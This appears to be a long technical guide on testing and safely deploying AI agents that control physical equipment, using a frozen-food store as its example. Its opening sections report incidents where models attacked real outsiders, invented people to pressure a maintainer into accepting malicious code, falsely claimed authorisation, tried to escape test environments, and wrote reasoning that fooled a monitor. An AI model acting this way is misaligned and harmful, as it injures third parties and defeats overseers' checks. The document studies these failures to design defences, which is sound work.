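The internal research model's target, a practice machine, shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. The evidence was mixed. For example, security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back suspiciously fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet, and it took the strangers' machines it found there for those of other contestants.

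This model also read the evidence with a bias, though a smaller one than Mythos 5's. It counted 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign of the real internet, while a fresh copy of the model counted 66 per cent. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75 per cent of replays.

Much later the model noticed a real company's name, wrote that the company was out of scope and stopped. In July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign, but in replays from that point the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

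Telling the model it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason made far more difference. With this instruction, the model gave up the task in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

#### Opus 4.7 recognised a real company

Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its practice target, searched more widely, and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Its reasoning described the site and its users as real, but it assumed the company had agreed to take part because the site was reachable and the name matched. When researchers asked whether the model had authorisation, it said yes in 75 per cent of samples. When they then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no authorisation.

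Evidence that the company was real therefore made little difference, while evidence about permission made a great deal:

| What researchers added to the transcript | Any contact with the real service | Changes, scans or attempts to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the service forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
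| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely, resembles Opus 4.7 more than the other two. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated outsiders' machines as part of the exercise. It had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times.

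So only two of the four models took the real internet for a simulation. The other two were mistaken about what they were permitted to do, and a clearer sign that the world was real would probably not have stopped them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July 2026. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access to match what a human attacker would have. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times across ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

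In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an alert person prevented it.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much evidence would correct this. The model continues from a written summary of its earlier work when a transcript grows too long. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to that summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise or that the internet was real, and let the model continue in a simulator. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also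 added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

Yet when they only asked the model about the attack, roughly four clarifications were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A builder who checks an agent by asking it questions could therefore get the right answers even if the agent acts wrongly.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all favouring a simulation. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects also contain one. In 34 per cent it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be the intended one. In 17 per cent it argued that no responsible designer would let it attack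 a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. An agent controlling equipment could easily make the same mistake. In the frozen-food store, it could reason that nobody would let a test thaw real food, so this food can't be real.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic at first blamed mainly the tests. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It had good reasons for this view. The prompts were false, practice networks often contain realistic details, and models in a capture-the-flag exercise are told to attack something. None of the models pursued a goal of its own, and the research model had stopped when it recognised a real company.

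By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It cited biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. The replays support Anthropic's revised view, because a model that merely trusted a false prompt should have changed course as the evidence against the prompt grew, and Mythos 5 mostly didn't.

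A false statement about the network is less likely to explain the UK AISI case, because the connection was intentional. The test had other faults. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, which suggests that the test's faults don't fully explain the behavior.

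The two readings are compatible. Closing the network could have prevented the harm by keeping the models from reaching anyone, and so could using a more careful model, even with the network open. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now has tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and that it resumed most of its tests in October.

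Both organisations were investigating failures in which they had a part, so each has turned to METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers staff interviews and transcripts from outside the incident period. UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations then built simulated exercises to see how other models would behave. The table shows five Claude models, of which Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are the newest.

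| Model | Severely harmful act in Anthropic's exercise | Attempt to leave the test environment in Anthropic's coding tasks | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider in UK AISI's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

The two exercises give very different figures for the newest models, at least partly because they count different things. Anthropic counted any severe act, including inventing an identity, and the model running its exercise tried to provoke such acts. UK AISI's column covers only the last stage of an attack. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to leave its test environment, but Anthropic's own figure for the older Sonnet 4.6 is higher.

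In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model harms nobody if it attacks only what it correctly identifies as a simulation, but a model that is too quick to make that judgment will eventually mistake the real world for a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the two organisations disagree about what caused the improvement. Anthropic credits better training. Some of its newer training tasks are impossible because of a legitimate obstacle, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5, trained a branch of it with more of these tasks, and compared that branch with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the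 most biased reasoning, the average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the branch and to 4.1 in the released model.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that the newer models may simply be better at noticing when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and models that noticed generally did not attack. A model that thinks its targets are simulated tends to go ahead with the attack, but one that thinks its behaviour is being judged tends to hold back.

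Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that training matters, since both branches had the same starting point. But the scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, and the extra tasks could also have taught the model what such scenarios look like, so the dispute isn't settled. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to observe the newer models in situations they can't distinguish from ordinary work.

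### How the model's reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor is a language model that reads finished transcripts and flags sabotage or unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

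An agent's reasoning can still help a monitor detect harm. In the research model's case, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and the commands alone did not trigger one. A builder can run the monitor with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

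### What this means for agents that control equipment

Extending these cases to physical harm is an inference. In all four exercises at Anthropic and the one at UK AISI, the models were asked to attack something, and an agent in a frozen-food store would not be. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about settings outside cybersecurity.

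There are still reasons to expect agents to make the same mistake with equipment. Anthropic tested whether models would try to leave the test environment during ordinary coding work, and several crossed boundaries there too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from real use. The habit may come partly from training. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website or application was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right about the sandbox, but Anthropic suspects that training largely in simulations biases models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. An agent trained for a million nights in a simulated store would find that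 assumption correct even more often.

#### Say only what someone has checked

A prompt should not state that an agent is disconnected from the real plant until someone has tried to reach the plant from the agent's machine and failed. Generating the statement from an automatic check of the connection is safer, because the statement then changes when an engineer moves a cable. The builder should also read the summaries that an agent writes for its own later use. In the UK AISI case, the original summary contained the words "persona" and "sim", which carried the mistake into everything that followed.

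If nobody can be sure whether the agent will control the real plant or a simulation, the prompt can include an instruction that suits both, such as "Act as though every command reaches the real plant."

#### Name what is in scope, and leave a way out

An agent might be able to reach devices that are outside the scope of its task, so the prompt should list the devices it may control, name the person who authorised the work, and state what to do if a device disappears. The prompt should also include a working command for ending the task. The research model used such a command every time it had just lost its target, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to use one that was broken.

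An agent can also stop following a written limit within a few turns, as happened with the scope reminder. A fixed limit in the thermostat applies to every command, whatever the agent has concluded about its surroundings.

#### When unsure, treat effects as real

Suppose engineers ask the store's agent to let the air warm to −5 °C overnight, to check how well the digital twin predicts thawing. If the agent is connected to the real store by mistake, this ruins stock worth 20,000 euros. Stopping to ask an engineer costs 50 euros. If *p* is the probability that the store is real, asking is worthwhile when

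*p* × 20,000 > 50, or *p* > 0.25 per cent.

At one point Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1 to 2 per cent or less. In the store, even a 1 per cent chance means an expected loss of 200 euros, four times the cost of asking. An agent can therefore have good reason to check even when it is almost certain that it is in a simulation.

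The agent should not be the only judge of *p*, since what it has already done may bias it. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence much better than the copy in mid-task, so a builder could pass raw readings to a separate copy with no history or task to finish. Anthropic used fresh copies as a research method and did not test them as a safeguard.

#### What caution costs

An agent that never accepts that it is in a simulation may refuse legitimate tests. The closest evidence is about refusals in general, from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which found that two Claude models often declined to help with legitimate safety research. Caution can also make a model less useful in daily work. Anthropic left its early obstacle tasks out of Mythos 5's final training partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them much more usable.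 Anthropic now thinks the tasks were not particularly responsible for this and that leaving them out was a mistake.

Treating simulated food as real should cause little trouble in most equipment tests, because a simulated store exists to show what an agent would do in the real one. Tests that require something destructive, such as the deliberate thaw, are harder. The agent should run one only if a named person has authorised that particular test and confirmed that the controller is disconnected, and it should give no weight to its own guess that the food isn't real. If that person is unavailable, the test has to wait until morning.

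## How to test an agent before it controls real equipment

Published safety tests can measure whether a model understands physical danger, but most of them show the model the danger. A test of the frozen-food store's agent must hide the warm pallets from the agent but tell the grader (the person or program that judges each run) whether they thawed.

### What existing tests measure

Running real tools thousands of times to find rare accidents is slow and sometimes dangerous. In 2023 Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates the tools by generating a plausible reply to each call the agent makes. A second language model then evaluates the transcript for whether the agent took undue risks. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites the ToolEmu paper, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, for the finding that agents take risky, irreversible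 actions with tools.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *IS-Bench* that this work does not address physical harm. An emulated freezer has no core temperature unless someone specifies one in the emulator's instructions, and a judge that reads only the transcript has little more information than the agent had.

#### Hazards in the instruction or the scene

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested household agents on 450 hazardous tasks and 300 harmless ones in a simulated home. Many of the hazardous instructions state the harm outright, such as "Break the Vase". Of nine agent designs running on GPT-4, the most cautious refused 10 per cent of the detailed hazardous tasks and 32 per cent of the more abstract ones. In 50 longer tasks, the agent had to take a precaution along the way to do the work safely, such as turning off a burner within two steps. The best design completed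 70 per cent of these safely.

A harmless-sounding instruction is a harder test. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had agents control a robot arm by writing code and looking through a camera. One task was to turn on a switch that powered a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. Depending on the model, the agents did harm in 71 to 100 per cent of the tasks in which the user meant no harm. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any of these tasks. GPT-6-Astra did harm in 71 per cent of them at low reasoning effort and 94 per cent at high effort, probably because extra reasoning made it better at finishing the job. The percentages imply that there were only 17 tasks, with harm in 12 at low effort and 16 at high effort.

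In Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests, models answer questions about danger instead of acting. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos on hospital injury reports. Another 164 items pair a picture with a physical limit. For example, the model is told that a robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and has to point to the objects the robot may lift. The leading models named the likely injury in 92 per cent of the written scenarios. On video, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower and GPT-5 40 points lower. With the pictures, models broke the stated limit in 39 to 75 per cent of cases.

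A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to what the store needs. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for a person's help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's latest reasoning model for robots outperforms its predecessor at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It refers readers to a separate safety report for details of the benchmark.

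#### Hazards that appear during the task

Lu and colleagues' benchmark has 161 simulated household tasks containing 388 risks, some of which become visible only as the agent acts. In one task, the agent has to put an apple on a plate but can't see that the plate is dirty until it opens a cabinet. A program checks each safety condition at the point when it matters, so the plate has to be clean before the apple goes on it. If the program checked only at the end, an agent that wiped the plate afterwards would pass. The store needs the same kind of check during the task, because food that thawed and refroze is cold again by morning.

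The table combines scores from Lu and colleagues with later ones from Zhao and colleagues, leaving out the runs with predictive guardrails.

| Model | Year | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 77.6% | 23.0% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 2026 | 96.2% | 20.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 98.7% | 28.3% |
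| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2026 | 97.5% | 27.5% |

Three of the four newer models finish nearly every task, but there is no sign that they work more safely. The later safety figures may be stricter, because they count only confirmed successes. Among runs that allowed a safety verdict, 23 to 34 per cent were confirmed safe.

The 2025 models mostly failed to notice hazards. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exact safety conditions, it met 91 per cent of those that came into play, and its safe completion rate rose to 67.5 per cent. This is a good reason to put the effects register in the agent's prompt. The interface also affected the result. When the objects in each image were marked with boxes, the share of hazards that models identified in advance rose by an average of 13.5 points. The store's agent should therefore be tested with the same interface it will use at work.

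#### What the graders can see

The grader in Lu and colleagues' benchmark reads the simulator's full state, so it can detect a dirty plate before the agent does, but it can't detect anything the simulator doesn't model. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator has no "wet" state, so their program can't judge tasks that involve pouring water. They also have GPT-4 judge the agent's plan. *SPOC* (2026), a later benchmark, points out that agents in this simulator can fill objects with water without using tools.

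Sun and Zhang had people judge each run from video and the final scene. Video can show a damp cloth touching a memory module, but not whether the module still works. In ASIMOV, people answered the same questions as the models, and Jindal and colleagues dropped questions on which too few people agreed. This makes the answers more reliable but probably also removes many cases where the available information doesn't settle whether an action is safe. The store's agent faces such a case when it can't tell warm pallets from cold ones.

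These benchmarks also provide little evidence about industrial equipment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robots are still concentrated in household simulators.

### Two worlds with the same readings

Testing an agent on pairs of instructions, one safe and one dangerous, makes it harder to score well by approving everything or rejecting everything. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has one such pair for each of 1,512 household pictures. For instance, lighting a candle on the coffee table is safe, but putting it on the windowsill could set fire to the curtains. On average, 13 models approved 88 per cent of the safe instructions and rejected 30 per cent of the dangerous ones. They judged both instructions correctly in only 24 per cent of pairs, and in most of the others they approved both.

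Other benchmarks keep the request the same but change the situation. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026) changes one decisive value and checks whether the agent's action changes when it should. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) takes 618 tasks in simulated apps, plants clues to a hazard in records the agent reads for the task, such as texts and emails, and pairs each task with a version that has no hazard.

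A test for omitted effects needs two worlds that differ physically but give the agent the same readings. The design below is a new proposal that combines parts of these benchmarks, and nobody has validated it yet. For the store, it works like this:

1. The tester picks an effect from the register and the action that causes it. Here the effect is thawing and the action is raising the set-point to −14 °C.
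2. The tester builds two simulated stores that give the same readings, based on the two afternoons in the earlier example. In the cold world, as on the Monday, the food is at −20 °C. In the warm world, as on the Tuesday, some pallets have cores at −11 °C. Earlier readings must match too if the agent remembers them.
3. Both worlds offer a way to find out. The agent can open the delivery log or ask an engineer for a probe reading, but the task doesn't tell it to.
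4. The agent runs in both worlds with the same random seed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses shared seeds to compare planning methods under identical conditions. Here, the seed fixes everything except the food's temperature and what follows from it.
5. The grader records the agent's checks, its set-points and the highest core temperature after its decision. It ignores the agent's own account, because Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, found agents that reported completing tasks when the state of the system contradicted them.

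Until the agent checks something, it has the same information in both worlds and should act the same way. If it raises the set-point less often in the warm world before checking, the tester has probably left a difference between the two worlds' readings.

#### Scoring the pairs

The inspection score is the share of runs in which the agent checks the food before raising the set-point. Pair success is the share of pairs in which the agent raises the set-point in the cold world and leaves it unchanged in the warm one.

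An agent hesitates needlessly if it asks for the same fact twice, or refuses to raise the set-point after a probe has shown −20 °C. A first check in the cold world is reasonable, because the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in. The tester should also add a control world where the interface already shows a fresh probe reading, so any further check is needless.

The table shows how five simple agents would score.

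| Agent | Checks before raising | Pair success | Needless checks in the control world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always raises the set-point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never raises it | – | 0% | 0% |
| Always checks, then raises it anyway | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always checks, then acts on the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checks only when in doubt, then acts on the answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

*Seen Is Set in Stone* cites studies in which agents found useful information but didn't use it, called tools they didn't need, or acted on information that had expired. A variant of the test for expired information would give the agent a delivery log that nobody has updated since yesterday.

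A test that measures only caution can make an overcautious agent look safe. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave robot planners 6,069 instructions they should have declined or questioned. Some required a sense the robot didn't have, such as smell. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or questioned 39 per cent of the instructions. Better prompting raised the figure for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 16.5 to 93.6 per cent. But a planner that declined everything would have scored 100 per cent, so this improvement alone doesn't show better judgement.

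*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that an agent uncertain about something safety-critical look from a better angle, make a limited probe or ask. It also warns that these checks take time and effort and need their own safety assessment. In the store, for example, someone has to open the door to probe a pallet, which lets in warm air.

#### Variations and limits

In some pairs, the same action is correct in both worlds, for instance when the only difference is whether the pallets hold peas or chips. The grader still has to check that the agent chose that action. In one part of *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, the model Phi chose the same action in both worlds of every such pair, but the action was correct in only half of the pairs.

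If neither world offers a way to find out about the effect, no agent can reliably pass. For example, the agent can't find out whether the fans are disturbing the neighbours, so the builder needs to add a sensor or a fixed limit before testing the agent's judgement.

The builder should keep some pairs out of training, or the agent may learn only to open the delivery log. The prompt and tools should match those in the real store, because some models behave differently when a test seems artificial. Even then, the pairs cover only hazards that somebody thought to include. The simulated version of the Cairo lamp project has the same limit.

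### How many trials are enough

Shapira and colleagues point out that one counterexample can prove a weakness, whereas showing that a system is robust usually takes extensive evidence. Suppose an agent does no harm in *n* independent trials. If each decision has a probability *p* of doing harm, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that would make this chance 5 per cent:

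(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, meaning trials with no harmful decision, the upper limit on the agent's rate of harmful decisions is about 1 per cent. At 96 decisions a day, that rate would mean about one harmful decision daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials can't show that. The agent makes 35,040 decisions a year, so lowering the limit to one harmful decision a year would require about 105,000 clean trials.

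Testing in the warm world needs far fewer trials for any one hazard. Suppose warm pallets arrive on one evening in 50, or about seven times a year. If the agent thaws nothing in 300 independent warm-world evenings, the upper limit on its thaw rate is 1 per cent of warm evenings, or about one thaw in 14 years. This assumes that the simulated evenings resemble real ones and that the estimate of one in 50 is right. The trials cover only thawing, so compressor wear and the overloaded cable need their own.

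A failure raises the number of trials needed. With one harmful result, the agent needs about 475 trials in total to keep the limit at 1 per cent. If the builder changes the agent after the failure, the count should start again, because the earlier trials tested a different agent.

Repeated runs of the same scenario are rarely independent. If each scenario has *m* runs and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then *n* runs are worth about

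*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent trials. Suppose 300 runs come from ten scenarios with 30 runs each. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, ρ is 1 and the test is worth ten trials. A clean record then allows a harm rate of up to 26 per cent. New deliveries, layouts and histories are therefore more informative than more runs of the same evening.

Safety equipment must meet much stricter limits than such tests can demonstrate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets reliability levels for safety functions. For functions that work continuously, even the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Showing this by trial alone would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years in one store. The store should therefore rely on simple, independent devices to prevent serious harm, and use trials to find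 out how often the agent would need them.

### Steps towards real equipment

Good benchmark scores don't show that an agent is ready for a particular site. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests a model's behaviour but doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a robot is allowed to do at a given site. A builder can collect evidence that the agent is ready by giving it control in steps.

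| Step | What the agent does | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | Commands the real controller, which is connected to a simulated store | Enough clean paired-world trials for each serious effect in the register |
| Parallel running | Reads live data and proposes set-points that nobody carries out | Correct units and timing, and a safe response to every simulated fault |
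| Limited authority | Changes the set-point within a narrow range, with independent cut-outs | Acceptable proposals during real or staged warm deliveries, and a successful test of every cut-out |
| Wider authority | Works within a range that the owner widens one limit at a time | Physical measurements that match predictions for long enough to include slow effects |

#### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the agent sends commands to the store's real controller while a computer supplies the sensor signals. This can reveal that the controller waits before restarting the compressor, or that it interprets −18 as Fahrenheit. The tester should also cut the power, freeze a sensor reading and delay replies to see whether the agent notices and whether the controller still operates safely. The food is still simulated, so the test can't show how real pallets warm.

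A small physical rig can fill part of that gap. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tests a language-model controller on a laboratory device with two heaters and on its digital twin. The twin simulates each proposed move, and a validator checks the result against fixed limits. If the move fails the check, the model tries again. After a set number of failures, a cautious fallback program or a person takes over. The controller held the target temperature about as well as a conventional one. The store could use a chest freezer and a few packs of food with probes inside. The probes are essential because the validator can reject only the harms that the twin predicts.

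#### Running in parallel

During parallel running, the old thermostat still controls the equipment while the agent reads live data and records what it would have done. An engineer can compare these proposed actions with the delivery log and with probe readings the agent didn't have.

The trial has to last long enough to include the hazard. If warm pallets arrive on one evening in 50, a 60-evening trial has a 30 per cent chance of including none. Staging a warm delivery with a test pallet is quicker than waiting for a real one.

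Parallel running can't show the consequences of the agent's own actions. Suppose the agent proposes −14 °C at five o'clock but the thermostat holds the store at −18 °C. The six o'clock readings then reflect the thermostat's setting, so the agent's next proposal doesn't show how it would respond to air it had allowed to warm. The thermal model can estimate what would have happened, but checking that estimate requires a trial in which the agent has some control.

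#### Limited authority

The owner could first let the agent choose set-points between −20 °C and −17 °C in one cold room. If the air follows the set-point, the food can't get more than 1 °C warmer than it would under the old thermostat, however long the agent keeps the air at −17 °C. Allowing at most four set-point changes a day would limit compressor wear.

The cut-outs must work without the agent or its software. A separate thermostat can force cooling whenever the air rises above −16 °C, a timer can enforce the compressor's rest period, and a circuit breaker can protect the supply cable. The thermostat needs its own air sensor, because a fault in a shared one could defeat both the thermostat and the agent. Someone should trip each device on purpose before the agent gets any control, and again at regular intervals.

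Suppose the agent makes one harmful decision a day and the cut-out fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent and the cut-out covers that harm, an accident happens about once every three years. The separate thermostat doesn't help with a pallet that was already warm when it arrived, so the store still needs a probe or a quarantine freezer.

A model's own safety behaviour can't replace these devices. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering their area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An independent light barrier that cuts the power would still work if the model failed to recognise the person.

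#### Wider authority

The owner should widen one limit at a time, so that any new harm can probably be traced to the latest change. The slow effects in the register determine how long to wait between changes. Ice crystals may take weeks to spoil food, so someone should open sample packs before the agent gets permission for larger temperature swings. Compressor wear takes months to appear, but counting compressor starts gives an earlier sign of it. The owner can then check whether the agent's savings cover the cost of any extra starts.

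The agent should return to the previous step if harm occurs or a measurement falls well outside the predicted range. It should also return if the model version changes, the prompt is rewritten or the compressor is replaced, because the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

#### Official guidance and machinery rules

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology. This supports keeping the cut-outs outside the agent's control, but operators still have to decide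 how many trials are enough and how quickly to widen the limits.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The store's builder can probably keep the agent out of that category by leaving every safety function to the separate thermostat, timer and breaker. If the builder removed the thermostat and relied on a learning agent to prevent dangerous conditions, the agent might need that assessment.

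## How to detect physical effects during operation

No set of tests covers every hazard, so someone has to keep checking what the agent's commands do once it controls real equipment. A monitor for this can be a short program, separate from the agent, that repeats five steps:

1. *Command.* It records what the agent ordered and when, such as a set-point of −14 °C at five o'clock.
2. *Prediction.* A model of the store forecasts the readings that should follow.
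3. *Measurement.* A sensor reports what happened.
4. *Residual.* The monitor subtracts the prediction from the measurement.
5. *Response.* If the residual is large or persistent, the monitor holds the current command, returns to a safe set-point or calls a person.

### Check the result, not the reply

*Readback* means measuring the physical result of a command through a channel that does not depend on the software having accepted the command. An "ok" from a tool shows only that some program accepted the request, and the program may have misinterpreted it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes tools that return a success status with an answer to a different question, for instance because they ignored a filter. For commands that change something, it proposes checking that a later read returns the new value, but it does not test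 this. In the frozen-food store, that check would reach only the second row of this table.

| Reading after the agent writes −18 °C | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" from the tool | Some software took the request | The controller never received it |
| Set-point stored in the controller | The controller has the new value | The compressor has no power |
| Compressor current | The motor is running | The refrigerant has leaked |
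| Air temperature | The air is cold | The pallets arrived warm |
| Probe in a test pack | That pack is cold | Other packs are warmer |

The valve light at Three Mile Island belongs near the top of such a table because it showed whether the valve was receiving power, not whether it was open.

A readback also needs a way to report that it is too early to tell. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) give each action a check that returns true, false or unknown. If a compressor has to rest for several minutes before it restarts, a reading of no current during that time should count as unknown, because false would prompt the agent to send the command again. They also require checks to be read-only so that they are safe to repeat, which is harder to guarantee for physical measurements than for a database.

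### Choosing sensors from the effects register

The register lists a possible sensor for each effect, and the delay column shows how quickly that sensor has to respond. Some effects need more than one sensor. A probe inside a test pack measures the temperature the owner cares about, but it responds slowly. If the air warms by 4 °C, a pack with a time constant of 20 hours warms by only 0.2 °C in the first hour. An air sensor reacts at once but can't detect a warm pallet. The store needs both, plus a current sensor on the compressor to distinguish a failed motor from an open door. The supply cable can overheat within minutes, so a meter that reports every 15 minutes is too slow.

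A sensor's position matters as much as its type. Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, describe a two-storey test building whose builders embedded sensors in the walls because they wanted to track moisture there as well as humidity in the air. In the store, the test pack should sit where food warms first, probably on a top shelf near the door.

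Some effects have no sensor, or none worth its price, so people on site have to report them. The register lists a phone number for the neighbours behind the outdoor fans. A call is good evidence of noise, but neighbours may not call even when the fans are noisy. If each noisy night has a 10 per cent chance of prompting a call, there is still a 10 per cent chance of hearing nothing after 22 noisy nights. Someone should therefore ask the neighbours directly in the first week. Shop staff can do a daily round to check specific things, such as whether there is frost on the coil, whether the compressor sounds different and whether the packs in the sample crate feel soft. They should record the time of each observation so that an engineer can match it to the agent's commands. Staff may also notice harms missing from the register, which a sensor bought to detect one listed effect is unlikely to pick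 up.

### Weighing the model against the sensor

A digital twin corrects its estimates by a fraction of each residual, as the section on simulators explained. A *Kalman filter* calculates that fraction, called the gain, from two uncertainties:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*), and new estimate = prediction + *K* × residual.

*P* is the variance of the prediction's error (the square of its typical size), and *R* is the variance of the sensor's noise. If the air sensor is typically off by 0.5 °C, *R* is 0.25. If the prediction is equally uncertain, *K* is 0.5 and the twin moves halfway to the reading. If the builder states that the model's typical error is 0.05 °C, *K* falls to about 0.01 and the twin barely moves toward the reading.

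The formula is only as good as the builder's statement about the model. Suppose frost on the coil lets the air warm by 0.02 °C every 15 minutes, while the model predicts no change. After a day the air is 1.9 °C warmer. With a gain of 0.5, the twin's estimate has also risen by 1.9 °C, apart from noise. With a gain of 0.01 it has risen by only 0.7 °C, so an agent that reads the twin sees a store more than a degree colder than the real one. *A digital twin is just a model. And your model is wrong*, an opinion piece on the digital-twin industry, argues that vendors tune this weighting to suit their demonstration data, and that the twin then drifts away from the machine in use. It gives no survey to show how common this is, but the frost example shows how it can happen.

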